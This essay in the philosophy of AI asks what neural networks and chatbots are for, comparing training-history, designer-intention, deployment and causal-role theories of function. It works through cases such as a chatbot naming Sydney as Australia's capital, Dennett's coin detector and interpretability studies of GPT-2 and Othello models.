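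His main example is a network that learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. It used a method called Q-learning. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, the system keeps an estimate, written Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow in total. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received. Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate.

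For example, suppose that a player at a fork can go left, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or right, which earns nothing but leads to a room where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Let all the estimates start at 0, let γ be 0.9, and let the system add half of each error to its estimate. The first time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for going right doesn't change. It then opens the chest. The error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. Its estimate for going left can never exceed 1, so after two attempts it already rates going right higher, even though that move earns nothing in itself.

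Credit for the 10 points has passed back from the chest to the turn at the fork. The system now goes right *because* going right leads to reward later, and Butlin calls such behavior instrumental. In his view, a system has goals and is an agent when its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to such connections between actions and later reward. Such a system also has parts with functions, but many things have functions without having goals.

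Since the standard comes from history, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents. Engineers could record what the game-playing network does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy would also turn right at the fork, but its training only compared its moves with the recorded ones, regardless of what those moves led to, so Butlin denies that it is an agent. He also says that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because of how it was trained.

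Butlin applied this test to language models such as GPT-3 and concluded that a model with only pre-training is not an agent. During pre-training, the next token comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so the model cannot learn to exploit the effects of its own outputs. He says a language model could produce one output for the sake of later ones only if, during training, its outputs had affected its later inputs and whole sequences had been evaluated. Reinforcement learning on complete answers seems to meet both requirements, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next and the reward depends on the whole answer. A current model that learns by working through a long programming task, where reading a file earns no reward itself but makes a later fix possible, is even more like the player at the fork. If Butlin is right, many of today's chatbots have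 goals as well as functions.

However, a system doesn't have to be an agent to malfunction; it only needs a function. If training gives the chatbot that answers "Sydney" the function of answering correctly, the chatbot has failed by a standard of its own. Those who think training gives networks functions disagree about whether the chatbot has that function or only the function of continuing text.

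### Likely words or right answers

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, published in a journal in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any internal state of a model that learned only from text could be about the world. They say the state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have favored it for carrying that information.

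*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) observes that every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire, so if the first condition were enough, representations would be everywhere. The condition alone also could not account for errors, such as mistaking the crumpled paper for a cat.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can carry the right information, because people who live in the world write the text. This connects the models to the world only indirectly, but most people are also connected only indirectly to quarks and ancient cities. The condition about selection is harder to meet, since pre-training rewards a model for predicting words. Their main argument therefore relies on fine-tuning. When developers adjust a chatbot to give more accurate answers, success depends on how things are in the world. Internal states that help the chatbot give true answers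 persist *because* they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of carrying it.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's account, and tests it by imagining that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland.

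Suppose Poland moves its capital, and a language model asked to name it still answers "Warsaw". Nothing inside the model has changed, but whether its answer is a success depends on its task. The answer is now wrong if the task is to name the capital, but it is as good as before if the task is to produce the most probable next word, because people still write "Warsaw". Observing the model's answers doesn't show which task it has, since both descriptions fit those answers equally well before the move.

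Williams decides between them by asking what stabilized the model's habits. In pre-training, the updates depended on which word came next in the text, not on whether the text was true. A model with only pre-training therefore has the function of predicting probable text, and its answer after the move is a success. In fine-tuning with human ratings, raters mark answers down for being false or incoherent, so whether an answer is right helps cause the change in the weights. A model with this training can have the function of giving true answers, and so it fails when it says "Warsaw".

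By the same reasoning, whether the answer "Sydney" is a failure depends on how the model was trained. A model with only pre-training that names Sydney as Australia's capital, in a context where people would probably write that, has done what its training stabilized, but a chatbot that raters have trained to be accurate has failed if it gives the same answer. Williams says that the words "Australia" and "Sydney" probably occur together more often than "Australia" and "Canberra" do.

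Williams's argument moves quickly from what raters say to what is true. Raters can mark down only answers they believe are false, so a rater who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia would reward that mistake. Williams's distinction between pre-training and fine-tuning doesn't settle whether training then selects for truth or for the raters' approval. He does show that the two stages give different feedback, and that on Shea's account this difference matters to what counts as success.

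### Tracking the world in order to predict text

Some parts of a pre-trained model may be about more than words. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. A model with some grasp of physics would better predict the words of a physics textbook. So training on prediction could select for the ability to keep track of things outside the text.

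The clearest evidence comes from a 2022 experiment, described by Goldstein and Levinstein, in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or any mention of a board. The researchers then trained separate programs to determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. These programs were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model also hadn't simply memorized games. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left out all the training games that began with one of them, the model played those games equally well.

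Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from such work that prediction alone may sometimes give internal states the function of tracking the world, most plausibly in areas with strict rules. The case is strong for Othello because the legal moves depend entirely on the position, so states that track the board would have lowered the loss by doing so. These states can be for both tracking the board and predicting moves. Millikan likewise counts both moving blood and thereby feeding the organs as functions of the heart.

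Capitals are a harder case, because people write false things about them. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model adds a particular list of numbers to its internal activity, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the method made the right city more likely without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

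The model contains a step that maps countries to capitals, and training could have produced it for either of two reasons. The step may have lowered the loss by matching countries to their real capitals, which the model then used to predict text. Such a model could even start from the true capital when it imitates someone who is bad at geography. Or the step may match only words that usually occur together, in which case real capitals play no part in explaining why it exists.

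Williams proposes an experiment to decide this. Researchers would change the model's internal activity in two separate ways, once to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely and once to fit the common pairs of words more closely. They would then see which change improves performance more. The two sets of pairs differ for countries like Australia and Nigeria, whose most famous cities are not their capitals. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model with only pre-training, and truer answers for one fine-tuned with ratings.

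One existing study, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, comes close. They pushed the internal activity of two language models away from the pattern that matched a city's real location, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Because the models had only been pre-trained, Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how true. He also objects that they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the models' information about which words go together.

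His first reservation shows how much this approach depends on history. An experiment can reveal what a part contributes to some measure of performance, but researchers need to know how the model was shaped before they can say which measure sets the standard. Someone who thinks standards come from users would choose the measure differently and could get a different answer from the same data.

### What checkable answers add

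Williams's argument extends to training in which a program, rather than a person, checks the answers. A human rater may prefer an answer because it is polite or sounds confident. Neither quality affects the result when a program compares the final number in a solution with the correct number, so correctness more directly affects which habits survive.

How much this adds depends on what the program checks. Suppose it compares answers about capitals with a stored list. If Poland moved its capital, the program would keep rewarding "Warsaw" until someone corrected the list. The reward is only as accurate as the list, which people wrote. The right answer to a sum, by contrast, will not change. If the model writes computer code, the program can run it, so the reward depends on what the code does, within the limits of the tests.

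Checkable rewards are therefore the best evidence for functions such as getting sums right and writing code that works. They are weaker evidence that a model has states whose function is to carry information about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are more promising candidates for functions that concern the physical world. These models are trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement, and at least some of their internal states survive because they help the robot bring about a certain result. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think a camera or a body is enough by itself, since a language model attached to a robot gains no such functions if the connection played no part in its training.

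They also raise the possibility that training gives models functions and contents that fit no human concept. A model may track some feature of the world that helps it to predict or to earn rewards, but that people have no word for. If so, a state may be for tracking something other than capitals or the word "capital".

### Is fine-tuning too small to matter?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects the argument from fine-tuning. He agrees that pre-training gives a model no functions that concern the world. To support this, he imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict text in this language very well, although there would be nothing for it to represent. But he finds it odd to suppose that fine-tuning supplies the missing functions. Pre-training is what made language models so impressive,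 and GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without being fine-tuned itself. He argues that a relatively marginal procedure should not give meaning to a system that lacked it.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) supports part of this. It argues that fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness mainly controls a model's outputs without significantly altering its internal representations, and notes that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without such training.

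Grindrod's thought experiment shows that success at prediction doesn't always require information about the world, but it doesn't show that training on real text never selects for such information. Real text, unlike his artificial language, is shaped by the world that people write about. His complaint about size is also weaker than it looks, because on the selected-effect theory a thing's function depends on why it is there, and a brief process can explain that as well as a long one. The evidence about GPT-3 is from 2020, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do.

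The objection is stronger against claims about particular parts. If pre-training built the step that leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and fine-tuning did not change it, then the step exists because it was useful for prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that fine-tuning can give an old state a new function if the state persists because it helps the model give true answers. Showing this requires evidence that fine-tuning would otherwise have changed or removed the state. Their reply also raises the question of which stage of training determines the state's function.

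### Functions that come with the language

Grindrod proposes looking at the history of the words instead of the history of the network. On Millikan's theory, words and sentence forms have functions too. People keep using a word because speakers and hearers both benefit when it has its usual effect. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence has this function because of the history of its form, even if the speaker is lying or nobody believes the sentence.

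A sentence therefore needs the right lineage to be meaningful, but it doesn't need a thought behind it. If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the marks mean nothing, because they look like English only by coincidence. A language model, by contrast, produces English because it learned from a vast record of people using words for their purposes. Grindrod argues that the model became sensitive to the factors that led people to use those words. The words' functions thus help to explain why the model produces them.

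On this proposal, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" means the same whether a chatbot or a person produces it. The sentence's function is to give its readers a true belief, and it fails to do so. The answer can therefore be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. But that standard applies to the sentence and doesn't show whether the network is working properly. Similarly, a beaver's splash at a harmless log is a false alarm even when nothing is wrong with the beaver.

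It is less clear where the lineage ends. Grindrod contrasts language models with a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the word before it. He thinks such a program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use words as they do. Yet the program also produces "Sydney" because people wrote it, and they wrote it because the word does something useful. Language models and the program seem to differ in degree. Grindrod admits that word functions explain word use differently for language models than for people, and says the idea needs further investigation.

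Grindrod also finds support in Gareth Evans's distinction between two kinds of name users. Some people know a thing directly and can add to what a community associates with its name, while others only pick the name up from other people. Everyone alive today is in the second group when it comes to Aristotle, and a model that learned only from text is in the same position for every name. But people in the second group still refer to the things named.

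A meaningful sentence is not always an assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn (2025) use functions to ask whether a chatbot can assert anything. They require that an asserter's outputs have descriptive functions and, because assertion is a social practice with rules, that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. Whether a model with only pre-training meets the first requirement depends on the disagreement between Williams and Grindrod over whether the function must come from the model's own training or can come from the language. Training to predict probable text does not seem to supply a descriptive function, but if the language can supply one, the model's sentences might still have the function of describing the world.

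No kind of function would satisfy the requirement about sanctions, because that requirement concerns how people can hold a speaker to account. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertion, in which an AI system produces an assertion on behalf of a person. For example, if a travel agent sends customers the chatbot's answer under his own name, he has told them that Sydney is the capital, and they can complain to him.

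## The view that designers and users decide what a network is for

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody made it to open bottles. Many people would explain what a chatbot is for in the same way, by saying what the company built it for or what they use it for. On this view, training is a manufacturing process, and it has no more to do with the chatbot's function than the heat of the furnace has to do with the corkscrew's.

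Even philosophers who explain the functions of organs by natural selection may treat tools this way. Neander defined an organ's function by what earlier organs did, but thought an artifact needs no such history. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* quotes, she argued that a designer gives an artifact its function simply by choosing it in the belief, or even the hope, that it will do what the designer wants.

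### How tools get their functions

Neander's view has the advantage of covering inventions. The first device of a new kind has no predecessors, and many prototypes never work. If the inventor's intention determines what a device is for, a prototype telephone that transmits only a hiss is still for carrying speech, even though it fails to do so.

But if a hope is enough, functions are very easy to create. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe. On Neander's account, she immediately gives the heel that function. If the heel then cracks, it has failed at something it was for, although most people would say that shoes are for walking and that she misused this one. According to the encyclopedia, theories based on intention make it hard to distinguish a thing's proper function from its improvised uses, because both come from what somebody intends.

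Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas have a more demanding theory. They start from a use plan, which is a way of using an object to reach a goal. For a corkscrew, the plan is to put the point on the cork, turn the handle and pull. To give the corkscrew a function, a designer must work out the plan and have a justification for believing that it will work, based on what the corkscrew's physical makeup enables it to do. The designer must also communicate the plan to users, who pass it on to other users. They call this the ICE theory, after intention, causal role and evolution, where evolution is mostly people deliberately telling each other how to use things.

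Their theory handles the shoe better, since no shoemaker has communicated a plan for hammering with it. It also fits a chatbot fairly well. The plan is to type a question, read the reply and rely on it, and the company communicates this plan through its advertising and the screen layout. The plan is harder to justify, because nobody can explain why billions of weights produce true answers in the detail with which a toolmaker can explain why a steel spiral grips a cork. A developer can point to good test results, but whether those are enough depends on how much knowledge of the mechanism the theory requires. If a company sold a text predictor as a tax adviser with no evidence that it worked, the theory seems to imply that the predictor never had the function of giving tax advice, so the company would have made a false claim about a product that had not malfunctioned.

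Beth Preston gives intentions a much smaller role. In her view, an artifact's proper function comes from a history of copying. People keep making plates because earlier plates held food, so holding food is their proper function. People also put plates under potted plants and use stacks of them to press water out of tofu. Preston calls these uses system functions, borrowing Cummins's idea that a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system.

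On this view, a use that nobody designed can become a proper function. Suppose potters notice that customers buy small plates to put under flowerpots, and begin making more of them for that reason. Catching water then helps explain why these new plates exist, so it becomes one of their functions. Preston accepts that the potters have intentions, but denies that the intentions come first. People form the intention to make a pot saucer only in a society that already has plates and potted plants, and they learn such intentions from each other as they learn about the objects.

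The same could happen with chatbots. If many people used one to practice Spanish, and the company released new versions largely because of those customers, then practicing Spanish would become a function of the later versions. This selected-effect explanation differs from the one in the previous section. Preston looks to the history of a product line, in which companies copy what sells, while Goldstein and Levinstein look to the history of the weights in one network. A network can have both histories, and they may favor different things.

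Preston's view has trouble explaining what a prototype telephone that only hisses is for, because the telephone has no history of copying and contributes nothing to any system. Millikan avoids this problem with derived functions, which come from the inventor's purpose, but Preston leaves them out. Some neural networks are also the first of their kind and do not work, so a theory of what networks are for probably needs to give intention some role.

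### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, separates what a device is like from what people want it for. He describes a soft-drink machine containing a device, which he calls a two-bitser, that recognizes US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put the device into state Q, and the machine sometimes rejects a good quarter.

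Some slugs would trigger the two-bitser as lawfully as quarters do, and an engineer could in principle predict which ones. So physics alone doesn't make quarters the right objects and slugs the wrong ones. According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector, and not a quarter-or-slug detector, only because the people who design, build, own and use it share the intention that it detect quarters.

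Someone then installs the two-bitser in a drinks machine in Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas have a different design, but those from 1966 to 1984 match US quarters in weight, size and material, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device accepts them as readily as it accepted quarters. Nothing inside it has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

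Dennett asks whether the device, when it accepts its first quarter-balboa after ten years of service in the United States, is correctly detecting a quarter-balboa or mistaking the coin for a quarter out of something like habit. He and Millikan both answer that it depends on how the device got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is already its function and the first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, though the device can acquire the new function as soon as someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

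A language model can move in a similar way. Suppose a company puts a model that has only had pre-training, with its weights unchanged, on a website where travelers ask for facts about countries. "Sydney", which could be a good continuation of a sentence about Australia's capital before the move, is now a wrong answer. If the company chose this model because its continuations are usually true, then on Dennett's account it has, from the first question onward, the function of giving true answers. It would not have that function yet if a faulty link had sent travelers to it by accident.

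The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two-bitser cannot distinguish the coins and so does its new job exactly as well as its old one. Probable text and true text differ, so the model is more like a two-bitser in a country whose coins are slightly too heavy. It would reject many good coins there, and one could reasonably blame the person who installed it. A new use can bring a new standard, but a device that falls short of that standard isn't necessarily broken.

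The case also does not clearly favor intention over history. The franchise holder's choice is an event in the device's past, and it explains why the device is in the machine. Dennett even uses Millikan's term when he says that the two-bitser would acquire quarter-balboa detection as its proper function. The case does rule out a theory on which the history of a thing's *manufacture* fixes its function for good. For a neural network, that would be a theory on which only training determines its function.

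Dennett meant the two-bitser example to answer Jerry Fodor, John Searle and others who held that artifacts get their purposes and meanings from people, while human minds have their own. On their view, a computerized encyclopedia that answers typed questions is a tool, even if it seems like a person, and its only goal, answering correctly, derives from its users. Dennett accepts this description of the encyclopedia but denies that human beings are different in kind. He would apply the same rules of interpretation to a person as to the two-bitser. If he is right, a chatbot's function is just as real even though it comes from outside the chatbot.

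### Parts that nobody designed

Many thermostats contain a two-metal strip that bends as the room warms. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that the strip has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there for that purpose, and that it would seem to lose this function if people used the thermostat for something else. Unlike the strip, which an engineer chose knowing what it would do, the attention heads that link "lamb" to "marinated" were not chosen by any engineer, and Trott had to run experiments to find out what they do.

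Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) addresses this difference. Its abstract, on PhilPeople, starts from the close association between the functions of technical artifacts and their design. Hurshman argues that the components of an opaque neural network have no functions derived from intentions. Engineers would need beliefs about how a component works in the system to give it such a function, and they have no such beliefs about individual parts of these networks.

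The argument is persuasive if one accepts a theory like Houkes and Vermaas's, on which designers must know why their plan will work. The whole network may still have an intended function, because a company can have beliefs about what its chatbot is supposed to do. But the argument implies that no part of the chatbot can malfunction by the standard of anyone's intentions. If a hardware fault scrambled an attention head, the chatbot might fail to do what its makers wanted, but the head would not be malfunctioning by that standard, because they had no particular intention for it.

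Hurshman's conclusion might also be temporary. Suppose researchers discover what a head does, and the company keeps it for that reason when it removes other heads to save money. The company would then have the belief that was missing, and would have selected the head much as the franchise holder selected the two-bitser.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the June 2026 conference abstract by Iwan Williams that proposes deployment functions, argues that intentions are better suited than training to set the standard of success for a model (ESPP, 2026). Williams had looked to training for that standard in the paper that used Shea's theory to ask what a model is for when Poland moves its capital. In June, his PhilPeople page listed no full paper on deployment functions.

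His proposal has two parts:

- An AI system has the system-level deployment function of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the component-level deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's doing G by doing F.

The second definition does not depend on what anyone believes about the component. Williams defends this with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted, concrete that would survive in the sea. Similarly, an attention head can have a function because it helps a chatbot answer questions, even if no engineer has examined it.

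The example is a good reply to Hurshman, but it is less useful against someone who thinks that functions come from history. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because the harbors they built with it lasted, then the fracture-resistant plates help explain why later batches contained the same minerals, and Preston could count forming plates as a function on that basis. Separating the two views requires a component that serves the system's present use but was not selected for doing so. The pre-trained model on the travel website is a better test. If one of its components helps to give travelers true answers, it has that deployment function, whatever training selected it for.

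### Three requirements for a theory of functions

Williams argues that deployment functions meet three requirements, and that functions based on training history meet only the first two.

One requirement is normativity, meaning that a function must set a standard that a component can fail to meet. Cummins's functions don't set such a standard, because a part that stops contributing just has a different role. Williams says deployment functions do, because the whole system is *supposed* to do something, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning.

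The word "characteristic" needs more explanation. As Williams states the definition, a component has a function if it contributes to what the system is for. A scrambled head contributes nothing, so by that definition it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform, as on Cummins's account. The company's intentions do not help directly, since they concern the chatbot and not the head. Williams could say that the head's characteristic contribution is what it did before the fault, or what the same head does in undamaged copies of the model. Either answer would work in ordinary cases, but the first relies on the head's past, though not on its training, and the second would fail if every copy had the same fault.

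The theory must also allow for misrepresentation. A component misrepresents if it has the deployment function of carrying information about something and fails to carry it. For example, one step inside a language model leads from a country to its capital. In a chatbot that people use to look up facts, this step helps by carrying information about capitals. If it leads from "Australia" to "Sydney", it misrepresents Australia's capital, even if training favored the step only for matching words that usually occur together.

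This result depends on how one describes the step's contribution. The step might help the chatbot by tracking capitals, or by tracking each country's most famous city, which is often the capital. If the second description is correct, the step performed its function for Australia, and the chatbot failed because that function was not enough. The same choice arises in historical theories, over whether the frog's snap is for catching flies or small black things. What users want determines what the chatbot should do, but not which of two correlated things a component's function is to track.

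Williams's last requirement is explanatory relevance. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to predict when a model will fail and to make it serve people better. They explain how its parts affect performance on the tasks people use it for now, even though training may have stabilized those parts for some other role. Williams concludes that deployment functions fit this research better.

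He is right about much of the research, and accepting his point would change how researchers should run some experiments. If deployment sets the standard, his earlier objection to Chen and colleagues fails for any pre-trained model that people use to find facts, because truth is then the right measure of its answers. But researchers also ask why a network contains a mechanism and why it behaves differently in untested situations. Those questions often concern training, so the third requirement favors deployment functions only for some explanations.

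### What developers write down

Two developers have published long statements of the intentions that, on this view, fix a network's function. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the character and behavior the company wants them to have. They are meant to be helpful to the people they work with, but also honest, ethical and safe, and not to undermine human oversight. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it intends its models to be useful to developers and users within limits that it sets.

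Both companies concede that training may not produce the model they describe. Anthropic writes that its methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the document. OpenAI writes that the models it offers do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Someone who thinks that intentions determine functions would take this to mean that the models sometimes fail to do what they are for. A selected-effect theorist can say instead that if training favored something other than what the company wanted, the model may be doing exactly what it is for, and the company failed to give it the intended function.

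The documents therefore show what the companies intend, but not that those intentions determine what a network is for. They also aren't entirely separate from the training history. Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, so a sentence in it can affect the weights as well as state what Anthropic wants.

### When the intentions conflict

Suppose a developer builds a general assistant. A hotel chain deploys it to answer guests' questions and sell rooms. One guest uses it to help a child with homework, and a fraudster uses it to write messages that appear to come from a bank. On Williams's definition, a system is for any purpose that someone designs, deploys *or* uses it for, so this assistant is for all of these things, including fraud.

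If the assistant refuses to write the fraudulent message, it fails to perform the function the fraudster gave it but does what the developer wanted. Williams can accept both claims, because saying what a thing is supposed to do does not require approving of it. For example, a crowbar that snaps during a burglary has failed to do what the burglar was using it for. But then we cannot say whether the assistant failed until we specify whose purpose we mean, and a popular assistant serves millions of purposes.

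One could reduce the number of purposes by ranking the people involved. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that some philosophers let designers decide what something is for, while others appeal to the practices and goals of users. Ranking designers first would exclude the fraudster, but it would also mean that the two-bitser in Panama is still for detecting US quarters, whatever its new owner bought it for. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and those generally above a user's. This ranking determines whose instructions a model should follow, but a purpose low in the ranking could still be one the model has.

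Houkes and Vermaas could point out that the fraudster's plan did not come from the designers. But users can also pass plans to each other, and fraudsters can teach other fraudsters. Preston's view gives a clearer result because it bases a thing's proper function on why people keep producing it. Fraud doesn't explain why the developer keeps releasing new versions of the assistant. The view also seems correct in the case where a criminal group copies a freely available model and keeps issuing new versions because they write convincing fake messages from banks. Fraud would then be a proper function of those versions.

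Statutes raise a similar problem, since many legislators vote for the same law with different aims. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses laws as artifacts with several intentions behind them, and considers whether something might count as law because the relevant community treats it as law. Searle says much the same about money, which can serve as a medium of exchange because people collectively accept it as money. Collective acceptance might also give a chatbot a public function, such as answering questions, that no single user could change. But the public agrees only roughly about what chatbots are for. People might agree that a chatbot should not make up the name of a country's capital, but disagree about whether it should comfort the lonely or write a student's essay.

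### Explaining behavior that nobody intended

Intentions can explain some of a device's errors. Dennett mentions that vending machine owners tolerate some slugs because a more sensitive detector would cost more than the slugs do. So part of the reason the two-bitser accepts a particular slug is that its makers knew about such slugs and decided not to exclude them.

Most errors in a language model have no such explanation. Nobody at the company decided that its chatbot should confuse Sydney with Canberra. The company's intention to build an accurate chatbot explains why the answer counts as an error, but not why we should expect this error instead of another. The training history does explain that, because if "Australia" occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", we can predict that a model trained on that text will tend to name Sydney as the capital and will make similar mistakes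 about other countries whose largest city is not the capital.

Purposes do better at explaining success in situations nobody foresaw. Dennett imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry it. For four centuries, the robot must find its own energy and avoid dangers such as a new freeway. Its builder cannot list the right moves in advance, but any move is wrong if it tends to leave the robot unable to protect the sleeper. If the robot walks away from a flood nobody predicted, the builder's purpose helps explain why it can do so. Likewise, a developer who wants a model to solve new problems chooses training tasks that reward solving them, and the intention affects the model's behavior through that choice.

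In cases like this the two views often agree about what a thing is for. The encyclopedia describes the anthropologist Dan Sperber's argument about seedless grapes. Growers want grapes that people like to eat. The fruit's biological function is to get animals to spread the plant, and it still does this, because people who like the grapes plant more vines from cuttings. The grapes serve the growers' purpose by performing their biological function. A chatbot whose training rewarded true answers, at a company that wanted true answers, is in a similar position.

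The views differ on what a network is for when training rewarded something its designers did not want. If raters preferred confident answers, a chatbot may answer confidently when it doesn't know. The developer's documents can show that nobody wanted this, and a user can fairly complain about it. But one has to look at what the raters rewarded to find out why the chatbot does it and where else it will probably do it.

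## The view that history does not matter

To learn what a part of a network does, researchers often experiment on the finished weights and set aside both what training rewarded and what the company intended. This is the usual method of mechanistic interpretability, a field that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as searching for the mechanisms by which a model works. In effect, researchers apply Cummins's definition of function. They pick something the network can do, then look for parts whose capacities account for it.

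### Finding out what a part does

A well-known example concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model usually continues with "Mary". They set out to explain this capacity to prefer the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice.

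To test a head, they replaced its output with its average output over other sentences, which removed its information about this one, and measured how much the preference fell. They also traced which heads affected which others, and identified a circuit of 26 heads. In simplified form, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use that signal to steer a third group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

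By Cummins's definition, a name mover has the function of copying a name, relative to this analysis of how the model completes such sentences. Someone who knew nothing about how GPT-2 was trained could establish this by running the same experiments on its weights.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a general account of when a network carries out a given computation. Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler program, which here might be "find the repeated name, rule it out, and output the other one". Researchers change one step of the program, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether both outputs change in the same way. If they do across many changes, the program is a good description of what the network does.

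Two of Wang and colleagues' findings fit this view less well. When they disabled the name movers, the preference for "Mary" hardly fell, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. A few other heads made the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues tentatively explained why both kinds of head were there by appealing to the model's history of training. Training had randomly switched off parts of the network, which may have favored backups. The opposing heads may be a hedge, since a confident wrong prediction raises the loss a great deal.

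The method also leaves several choices to the researcher. Millikan points out that one can analyze a washing machine's capacity to clean clothes, to rattle the dishes in the cupboard or to warm the room, and that nothing in the machine determines which to analyze. The researcher must also decide which inputs count. A modern machine may wash well if someone pours in hot water from a bucket, but the usual analysis leaves buckets out. Likewise, Wang and colleagues chose which sentences to study, and the same heads may do something else in other texts. The researcher must also decide how to divide a network into parts, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* treats as a core open problem. Attention heads are convenient units because engineers built them, but they may not be the units that do distinct jobs.

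Cummins could accept all of this, since he made functions relative to an analysis. Critics more often complain that his functions set no standard for a part to meet. Millikan says that clouds function *as* rain producers, much as a rock can function as a paperweight, without having a function in the sense of a purpose. If a name mover copies "John" instead of "Mary", the causal-role analyst can report that it did so and explain how, but needs a standard from somewhere else to call it a fault.

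### Horses and cows at night

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, argues that interpretability researchers need such a standard. Suppose an image network's pattern of internal activity for horses also appears when the network receives a picture of a cow at night. We would like to say that the network has mistaken the cow for a horse. But John says that interpretability methods mostly look for patterns that appear when, and only when, a certain thing is present. Such a method would label this pattern "horse or cow at night", which rules out error just as "cat or crumpled paper" did. A researcher might conclude that the pattern has a mixed meaning, when in fact it means "horse" and the network made a mistake.

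The dialogue's solution is to ask what training optimized the pattern to respond to. John adds that this solution at least addresses the problem, but may not be the right one.

A commenter on the dialogue proposed a test that ignores history. If the pattern leads the network to predict confidently that a flashlight would reveal a horse, and the flashlight reveals a cow, the network was wrong. If it predicts an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white spots, then "horse or cow at night" may be exactly what the pattern means. This is a good practical test that researchers could run on some networks. But it assumes that the network's predictions are about what the flashlight would reveal. A language model with only pre-training would pass the test by predicting "Sydney" wherever an author had written it.

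Another commenter doubted that history is any better at determining function. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, there was no selection against mistaking one for a horse. A selected-effect theorist can reply that the response survived because it detected horses, so detecting horses is its function even if it never had to distinguish them from cows. This reply requires evidence that the response survived by detecting horses rather than a broader class of large dark shapes.

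A third response was that safety researchers need to know only what a network will do, so it doesn't matter whether they call its response to the cow an error. This seems right for inputs they have already tested, but the label affects what they should expect on untested ones. A horse detector that poor light can fool will probably also respond to a deer in fog, but researchers would have no reason to expect that from a detector for "horse or cow at night".

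### Standards without history

Some philosophers think the present can supply a standard after all. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start from systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax and draws in oxygen, and so helps to maintain the conditions it depends on. An organism does this in a far more complicated way. On their account, a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

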